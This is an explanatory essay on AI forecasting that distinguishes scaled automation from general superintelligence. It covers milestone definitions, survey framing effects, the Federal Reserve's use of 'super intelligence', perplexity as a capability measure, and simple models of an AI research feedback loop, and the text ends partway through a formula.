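# Scaled automation and general superintelligence in AI forecasts: how the two are told apart and what is expected of each

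## What do forecasters mean by scaled automation and by general superintelligence?

Forecasters describe at least two kinds of future for artificial intelligence (AI), which people often confuse. In scaled automation, a company might run 100,000 copies of a competent AI researcher. Each copy reads papers, writes code, plans experiments and makes mistakes roughly as a good human colleague would, but it works around the clock, and the company can add more copies whenever it can pay for the computers. In general superintelligence, a company might run one system that understands problems no human researcher can. Its staff may be able to check some of the system's answers, but they could not have found those answers themselves, even with more time or more people. Either company would probably outperform a rival with only human staff, but for different reasons, so a prediction about jobs, growth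 or science that holds in one future may fail in the other.

### Basic definitions

*Scaled automation* is AI that multiplies the amount or speed of work at roughly human quality, without far exceeding the best people in all areas. "Capability-scaled automation" describes this but is not a standard term, and forecasters use several labels of their own.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call their version of scaled automation "Cognitive Industrialization". They reason that computing power per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given job by a factor of about three a year, so the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under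 $1,000 in ten, even if AI became no cleverer. Work that only the richest laboratories can now afford to hand to AI would become a commodity. The fall could be slower in practice because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, useful work may come to need larger and costlier models, and companies may spend much of the new computing power on research instead of on serving customers.

Scaled automation comes in degrees. Under *partial automation*, some necessary tasks still require people and become bottlenecks. Under *full automation*, AI and machines can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people can. They don't have to be better than people, let alone far better.

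*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) puts both degrees under the heading "replacement doctrine". Its holders expect AI to take over some or most human tasks and to do them faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They also expect the existing economic and geopolitical order to stay in place. Someone can expect scaled automation without accepting this second claim, which is about consequences.

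*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI at about human level across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten mental domains, such as memory and reasoning. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, which must be as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, rather than by its abilities. An AI system could meet one of these definitions years before it met another, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

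*General superintelligence*, often shortened to superintelligence or ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition that compares the AI with large organisations of people. Some forecasters use measurable thresholds instead.

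### Share of tasks and level of ability

These definitions concern how much human work machines have taken over and, separately, how far machine ability exceeds the best that people can do.

The question about share makes most sense on a task-based view of work, which is common in economics. On this view, a job is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, talks to patients and trains junior doctors. Machines take over tasks one at a time, so a job can stay half automated for years, and the tasks people still do may limit how much the automated half adds.

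| Case | Share of tasks automated | Ability compared with the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Low; a person does the job and AI helps with parts of it | Usually below |
| Partial automation | Anything short of all; people keep some necessary tasks | Roughly human level |
| Full automation at human level | All | Roughly human level |
| Narrow superhuman skill | Very low | Far above in one or a few domains |
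| General superintelligence | Open | Far above in virtually all cognitive domains |

Machines with narrow superhuman skill are old and common. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such a system a "savant" and gives a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor as examples. Every laboratory could own several savants and still leave nearly all of its work to people.

The entry for general superintelligence is "open" because the definition doesn't specify how much work such a system does. A newly finished system may have automated almost nothing outside the company that built it. Hospitals, courts and factories would still have to adopt it, some of the work would need robots, and a legislature could reserve certain jobs for people. Conversely, an economy could automate every task with machines that never outdo a good human worker. Many of the predicted consequences,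 above all for wages and output, depend mostly on the share of work automated, while others depend on how able the systems are. For example, Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose holders expect the first owner of a superintelligence to be able to neutralise every rival's defences. Having more systems of ordinary human ability would be a much weaker reason to expect that.

The share can mean either what machines could do or what they actually do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it measurably changes things like productivity and employment. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be shorter for AI. But a computer scientist who predicts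 AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Experts have trouble with these distinctions too. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs, and a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. Sarma and colleagues think the labour question covers deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap, but they also attribute the gap to how the survey questions were framed.

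### Good, Bostrom and Drexler

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do better still, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not by itself undermine the argument. A more important limit is that Good starts with a machine already better than every human designer, so his argument does not address what 100,000 automated designers of ordinary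 competence would achieve.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) calls the two possibilities a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, and an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond human level. Hutter imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. If everything in that society speeds up uniformly, its members may notice no change. Outsiders would see them think faster, which does not by itself mean that they think better.

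Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took up Good's argument and doubted that progress would pause, or even slow, at human level: the train would probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. The book also divides superintelligence into three forms:

- A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips anything that exists now.
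- A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far cleverer in kind, somewhat as people are compared with other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking faster, baking more or baking better cakes. A machine can have superhuman speed without superhuman quality, or the reverse. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) describes the less familiar case, a machine on limited hardware that thinks no faster than a person but is still superintelligent in quality.

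Scaled automation offers greater speed and numbers, so it is hard to distinguish from the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. Suppose that each of the 100,000 copies thinks fifty times as fast as a person, but none ever has an idea beyond the reach of a competent researcher. As a group they might still outperform any laboratory on Earth, and their owner could fairly claim to have a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2014 definitions. The claim looks weaker by his 1998 definition, which excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does, such as hold a conversation in real time. Genewein and colleagues prefer a standard based on outperforming large organisations. A body of 100,000 ordinary researchers is already a large organisation, so the copies would have to do better than such a body, not merely match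 it. They may well do so, and the same report lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible paths from AGI to ASI.

Extra copies help most when a task splits into parts that can be done in parallel, and they have to spend time communicating. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet: a person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter argued that the world may have a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day but does not have a thousand Mozarts. Another replied that earlier generations of scientists had made the easier discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish the two explanations, though the answer matters a great deal to anyone who expects human-level copies to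 transform research by sheer number.

One workable test is whether a human organisation with enough people and time could have produced the same result. If so, the result counts as scaled automation, however quickly it arrived. Otherwise, the system has some ability that extra copies would not supply. The test is better suited to classifying results than companies, because Bostrom expected each form of superintelligence to be able to create the others eventually. A company might start with 100,000 copies of an AI and use them to build a system that no researcher can follow.

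Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, went after a different assumption, that general capability has to sit inside one general agent, meaning a single system that pursues goals in the world. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Translation, engineering design, software testing and so on would each come from a more specialised service, and one of the services would be the development of new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do for its users. The argument for expecting this runs through tasks:

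1. Suppose that advances in AI allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI therefore allow the gradual automation of AI research as well, and each step can speed up the next.

The improvement in this loop happens across a whole body of tools and developers, so no system has to rewrite itself. The conclusion depends mostly on the first step, and a reader who doubts that AI can take over every human task has no reason to accept it in full. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that even narrow automation of search and testing could greatly speed up the use of those insights.

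Drexler also objected that Good's and Bostrom's definitions mix up learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Humans combine the two, but software doesn't have to. For example, a finished translation system can perform very well while learning nothing as it runs. A machine could therefore be far above human level at many tasks without being the self-improving mind that the word "superintelligence" tends to suggest.

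Drexler's proposal covers more than scaled automation, because the services he describes could reach superintelligent levels and together cover nearly every task. It also raises the question of whether AI will be organised as one agent or many services, which is separate from both the share of tasks covered and the level of ability. Language models have since made this distinction less clear, because one general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, although developers still adapt such models to particular roles.

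### Growth rates and kinds of forecast

Much of the disagreement about these futures concerns economic growth. Forecasters usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes earlier growth. At a steady annual rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so growth of 2 percent a year doubles output in about 35 years and growth of 15 percent in about 5. In 35 years, an economy growing at 15 percent reaches more than 130 times its original size.

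Economic growth has sped up enormously before. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, which seems right given that it is based on only two past jumps.

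A figure such as 15 percent growth can also appear in different kinds of statement. One is a *scenario*, a story about how events might unfold that is detailed enough for people to plan around. Its author must find it plausible, though not necessarily likely. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for while still disagreeing about how likely they are.

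A *conditional forecast* describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Genewein and colleagues calculate, for example, that effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips. Someone can accept this calculation and still expect the trends to break.

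A *probability* puts odds on an event, such as the even odds the surveyed researchers gave for 2047. Comparing many such odds with what happened shows how good the forecaster was. This method doesn't work for a story whose author never called it likely, even if it includes dates.

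## Where do forecasts draw the line between the two?

People can score a dated forecast only if it names an event they would recognise. "Superintelligence by 2035" hardly does so, because two people could observe the same AI in 2035 and disagree about whether it counts. Some forecasters have therefore set thresholds, most of which compare the AI with a particular group of people.

### Five milestones

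One detailed set of thresholds comes from AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's model follows a leading AI company as AI takes over more and more of the company's own research. It has five milestones:

1. An *Automated Coder* can do all of the company's coding work and so replace its entire coding staff.
2. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can do all of the company's AI research and development, which makes every human researcher there obsolete. It matches the top human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
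3. A *Superintelligent AI Researcher* is better than the company's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
4. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* equals or surpasses the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. An *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) outdoes the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its lead over them is twice their own lead over the median professional.

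An Automated Coder only partly automates AI research. Loosely speaking, an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, but it still needs people to decide which experiments the code should run. A Superhuman AI Researcher fully automates AI research at such a company, though the same system might be of little use to a law firm. The next milestone, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, is far better than the best people, but again only at AI research.

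Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the fourth milestone, is the first that covers cognitive work in general. No person comes close to it, since nobody is a leading tax lawyer, chemist and translator at the same time. But a large organisation could employ all three, so most of what such a system produced would still count as scaled automation. The line between scaled automation and general superintelligence therefore falls between the fourth and fifth milestones.

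The definitions determine only part of the milestones' order. A system that can do all AI research can also do the coding it requires, so a Superhuman AI Researcher cannot come before an Automated Coder. Likewise, an ASI cannot come before a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But an AI could match top experts in virtually every field before it was far ahead of them in AI research, which would reverse the order of the third and fourth milestones.

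The early milestones are also easier to connect to evidence. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, AI Futures start with measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a coding task an AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. They extend the trend, adjust it for things such as slower growth in computing power, and guess how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. This measure doesn't work for the later milestones, because any AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite score, whether it is slightly or vastly better than the best programmers. For these milestones, AI Futures estimate general ability from ability at AI research, a method they describe as very rough.

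### Twice the gap

The rule for ASI is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that a test of legal work gives the median lawyer 100 points and the best lawyers 140. The gap is 40 points, twice the gap is 80, and an AI reaches the ASI threshold for legal work at 140 + 80 = 220. In general, if *m* is the median professional's score and *b* is the score of the best people:

ASI threshold = *b* + 2(*b* − *m*) = 3*b* − 2*m*

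An AI that scored 180 would be better than every lawyer but would still not count as superintelligent. This is an advantage of the rule, because a forecaster can't declare superintelligence as soon as an AI beats the best lawyer by one point. The rule's unit is also fairly intuitive, because most lawyers know roughly how much better the best lawyers are than an ordinary one. The rule requires twice that difference.

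The arithmetic assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, even above 140, where no human has ever scored. Ordinary tests give little reason to believe this. If a second examiner squares every mark, the median lawyer has 10,000 points, the best have 19,600, and the threshold is 38,800, which is the square of about 197. A third examiner uses ratios. The best lawyers score 1.4 times the median, so two more steps of the same size put the threshold at 140 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 274. All three examiners rank every lawyer in the same order, but on the original scale they put the threshold for ASI at 220, 197 and 274 respectively.

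The rule also works only for tasks where it is possible to score well above the best people. If the median doctor reads 80 percent of a set of scans correctly and the best doctor reads 95 percent, the threshold is 125 percent, which no machine can reach. Many narrow tasks have a ceiling like this. "Virtually all" allows for some exceptions, and a longer or harder task may leave more room for improvement, but a forecaster who builds a test will have to decide how to handle these ceilings.

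The threshold also depends on the comparison group. For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, AI Futures measure the gap between the top and median researchers within a leading AI company, where even the median researcher is probably very good. Suppose the top researcher there scores 140 at AI research and the median scores 130. The threshold is then 160, but it would be 220 if the median came from the whole profession and scored 100. So "superintelligent" may mean a much smaller lead in the third milestone than in the fifth, even though the formula is the same.

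Some public statements use multiples, which assume much more about the scale. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Multiples make sense only on a scale with a true zero. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because 0 degrees is just the freezing point of water. Nobody has found the zero point of intelligence, so "1000x" conveys little more than that Wang expects a very large lead. The AI Futures rule avoids this problem by using only differences.

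It also compares the AI with individual people, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations. An AI could score 220 on every test and still do worse than a company of 10,000 people who divide the work well.

### Tasks, occupations and deployment

Surveys use other thresholds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", at which machines outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labour". Neither threshold requires machines to be much better than people, so both dates are forecasts of full automation and not of general superintelligence.

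Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to deployment, but that explanation fits the questionnaire poorly because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. Others may have reacted to the wording, since one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations. "Every task" may have made them think of a list of exam-like problems, and "every occupation" of surgeons, plumbers and nursery teachers.

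Wording affected the answers. AI Futures notes that researchers gave quite different forecasts when asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given chance. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this kind shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. That shift is at most about a fifth of the gap.

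In the survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labour, a gap of 104 years. The gap then shrank by 35 years in a single year. It would probably not have changed so much if researchers had held a settled view about how long employers take to adopt a finished technology. A simpler explanation, which AI Futures favour for forecasts of this sort in general, is that most experts had not thought very hard about the question.

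These numbers are now dated. The researchers answered in the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and their medians reflect what the field expected then. They still show that changing a few words in a question can move a forecast by decades.

Sarma and colleagues help keep such questions apart by distinguishing the stages of capability, deployment and societal transformation. Suppose that an AI can do all of a radiologist's work by 2028, most hospitals use it by 2034, and the number of radiologists and the cost of care have visibly changed by 2040. Any of these dates could be called the date radiology was automated. The AI Futures milestones are about capability, but for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, deployment could follow within weeks because the company that builds the system is also its first user.

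The stages also affect which evidence a government should act on. Sarma and colleagues recommend that it base safety and security measures on what AI can do, and adjust workforce policy when displacement or productivity changes appear. They suggest that anyone with a long timeline should reconsider if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are automation thresholds, and an AI could cross either one without being better than the people who used to do the work.

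Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so better definitions would not end the argument.

### The Federal Reserve's "super intelligence"

Public officials use the vocabulary more loosely, and in the United States a presidential order now requires them to. On 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described three ways in which "super intelligence", or SI, might affect the economy. The speech bears the plain title *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), and Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes much of it:

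- In the best case, productivity rises and both workers and owners of capital benefit. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment.
- In a less happy case, growth is also above average, but automation displaces some workers and unemployment rises.
- In the third case, the technology disappoints after heavy investment. Share prices fall, the economy slows, and it later recovers without the productivity gains.

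Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". None of them requires general superintelligence. The first seems to assume partial automation, because a country where machines did every task as well and as cheaply as people would have trouble staying near full employment. In the second, machines only have to be good enough and cheap enough to take some jobs. The third requires even less, since in it AI fails to earn back what investors spent on it.

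Warsh's remark about invention comes closest to describing something more than scaled automation. He said that superintelligence "could supercharge idea generation", and contrasted it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which led to decades of new inventions but did not automate the work of having ideas. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) reports that he also cited estimates that American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while the productivity of research has fallen by even more. Automated researchers of ordinary ability could add to that effort at low cost. It is hard to know whether they would add enough to offset the fall in productivity, but Warsh's remarks about ideas don't require machines to have ideas that no person could have.

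The Fed uses "super intelligence" because an executive order requires federal agencies to use the term, as Rugaber explains in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026), so the wording was not really Warsh's own choice. President Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. The Fed held the November conference to inform one of its task forces. In July, that task force's web page, the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), still described its subject as new technologies "including artificial intelligence".

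The order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence. Giella reports that this means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. Such systems include spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

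Not everyone in government has adopted the change. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, said Congress would reserve the term for frontier language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is closer to how forecasters use it. For now, "super intelligence" in a federal document from after September 2026 is best read as AI of any kind. Otherwise, someone searching official speeches for forecasts of superintelligence would mistakenly count Warsh's three scenarios.

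### Perplexity as a yardstick

A better way to separate the two futures would be to measure how far an AI's ability extends without comparing it with people at every step. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a candidate measure, which laboratories could use to compare models and agree on shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to guess the next word fragment, a stage called pretraining. To test it, they take text that the model has not seen and look at the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then:

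loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open problems in mathematics once it had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small compared with the change in what the models could do.

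Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from pretraining, and that the many other techniques mainly harness the intelligence it produces. If so, progress at prediction, as measured by perplexity, should be a good guide to progress in general. Perplexity also has no obvious ceiling at human level, unlike METR's task lengths. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one of several measures to track. He quotes a METR commenter who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because a large part of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

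Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thought it a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out what models gain after pretraining and does not allow a fair comparison between laboratories. Kaplan also thought such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs.

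Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, given in the Rupture Brief, support the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5. The whole difference arose after pretraining, so perplexity does not capture it.

Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this blind spot in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. The paper uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, because outsiders can measure their perplexity. It compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, the score rose over time 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). The result was about the same whether perplexity was measured on code or on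 web text. If the leading private models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, something like half of recent progress would have continued even if perplexity had stopped improving.

Comparing laboratories is even harder because each one tests on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. A loss of 0.8 at OpenAI may therefore not indicate the same capability as a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. A laboratory that wanted to look less capable could also test on less predictable code. Outside evaluators with a shared test could deal with this part of the problem, and Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing evaluators inside the laboratories.

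Even if all models were measured on the same test, their perplexity would not translate directly into the thresholds that forecasters use. No point on the loss scale corresponds to the best human lawyer or the median chemist, so a loss of 0.7 alone does not show whether a model is better or worse than either. Mathematical breakthroughs began near 0.76, but people learned that by observing what the models did, and they would have to do the same to learn what happens at 0.7. Perplexity is therefore a better measure of whether models are improving than of how far they exceed human ability.

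### Uneven ability

Another problem with any single score is that AI is much better at some things than at others. Current systems resolve open problems in mathematics but do worse on open-ended work, such as deciding what is worth studying or keeping a long project on course. Training probably explains part of this. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score outputs, and developers can check a proof or run a program far more easily than they can judge whether a research plan was wise. AI Futures allows for this unevenness by modeling coding and research taste separately.

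Suppose an AI scores 260 at proving theorems, 200 at writing software, 90 at choosing research questions and 90 at managing projects, on scales where the median professional scores 100 and the best people score 140. Its average is 160, so by that measure it beats the best people. But it is worse than the median professional at two of the four tasks, so it is not an ASI or even a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. "Scaled automation" doesn't describe it well either, because its score at proving theorems is far above the ASI threshold of 220. It is also too broad to be a savant like a pocket calculator.

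Asking whether a human organisation with enough people and time could have produced the same result does not settle the matter. Mathematicians had tried some of these open problems for years and failed. They might have succeeded with another thousand mathematicians or another fifty years, but nobody can run that experiment. A more modest approach is to classify such a system task by task and say which tasks a prediction depends on. A forecast about mathematics could then treat this AI as superhuman, while one about management consultancy should not.

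A related difficulty is that "virtually all" doesn't account for how much each task matters. If cognitive work consisted of 1,000 tasks and an AI were far better than the best people at 980 of them, most readers would probably accept that as virtually all. But if the other 20 included choosing which problem to work on and judging whether the answer is good enough, every project would still have to wait for a person. The AI would then meet the definition of general superintelligence even though the company that owned it had only partly automated its work.

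## How could automated AI research turn one outcome into the other?

Good's argument left open what a large workforce of automated researchers of ordinary ability could achieve. Whether a company with such a workforce would go on from scaled automation to general superintelligence depends on a feedback loop with four steps:

1. The company uses AI to do AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.
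2. Some of this research improves the company's software, which here means its algorithms, training data and code.
3. With better software, the company gets more from the chips it already owns. It can run more copies of the same AI or train a more capable one.
4. The company puts the extra or better AI researchers to work, and the loop begins again.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use an improved model for further AI research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

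Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, per day. On one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if all that capacity went to research and expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems. The estimate allows for an error of about a factor of ten either way. Even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

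Whether a feedback loop produces an explosion depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats AI improving AI as one positive feedback loop among others. Chip design is another, since engineers have long used better chips to run better design tools.

### A simple model

Let *S* be the level of the software and *R* the amount of research effort. In the simplest model, the growth rate of software, *g*, is:

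*g* ∝ *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' names for the two effects, "stepping on toes" for the first and "fishing out" for the second.

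Suppose first that a company has a fixed human staff, so *R* never changes. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. The company can keep up a steady pace only by hiring more and more people.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*:

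*g* ∝ *S*^λ · *S*^(−β) = *S*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1. Researchers often call this ratio *r*, the returns to research effort. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one.

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and suppose that the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes about 0.933 times as long as the last, or 7 percent less time. The total time for endless doublings is:

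1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 years

The acceleration is gradual at first. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 7.5 years, and its growth rate only doubles over that time. The next ten take 3.7 years. The infinitely many doublings after that would have to fit into another 3.7 years. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity, where a quantity rises without limit in a finite time. Physical limits would end the process before then, since no software can get infinite work out of a finite number of chips. At some point λ/β has to fall below 1, and nobody knows how many doublings would come first.

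With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. The first ten take about 14 years and the next ten about 28. The fixed human staff would need about 75 years for the first ten, so a feedback loop that weakens could still transform a company's software. The two cases differ by 0.2 in a single exponent, which is small given how hard these exponents are to measure.

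### Coding, taste and self-improvement

The simple model treats research as one activity. AI Futures divide it into coding and research taste because automating each has a different effect.

The first stage of their model ends with the Automated Coder, which may use at most 5 percent of a company's computing power. As AI takes over coding, the company can set up experiments faster, but its chips still limit how many it can run.

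In the second stage, AI matches the best human researcher's research taste and so becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends on how much the speedup in coding accelerates research overall, how good the AI's taste was when coding became fully automated, and how quickly its taste improves.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Further gains in coding make less and less difference, because the company is short of computing power for experiments. Better research taste, meaning better judgment about which experiments to run, still helps. If a company can run 1,000 experiments a month and ten of them lead to something useful, an AI that chose better might find twenty with the same chips.

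AI Futures therefore look for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, with no extra chips or better coding. This happens if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To estimate whether it would, AI Futures combine how much more value top researchers get from an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. They based the rate of improvement in taste on how quickly AI had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on a variety of other measures. This evidence is indirect, and taste could improve more slowly or more quickly than performance on those measures.

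In their median case, there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of their simulations. In 17 percent, they speed up at least as much as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, in which each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last.

In some simulations, the explosion fizzles out and the company doesn't reach superintelligence until it gets more computing power. In others, the company goes from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance in under three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30 and 60 percent. They are higher mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design,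 chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

These percentages are estimates from a model, and AI Futures describe many of its settings as intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusts the model less on how fast this transition will happen than on when it will begin.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) models the same software loop. It relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance, then raises the estimate to allow for gains in ability. It expresses both as an equivalent number of extra workers, which AI Futures consider a less natural unit than taste. The choice of unit matters because a thousand extra workers of the same quality are scaled automation, while taste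 better than any human researcher's is a step towards superintelligence.

### Partial automation and wider loops

The simple model also assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop this assumption and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no staff and no chips. They multiply three quantities:

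(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better software) > 1

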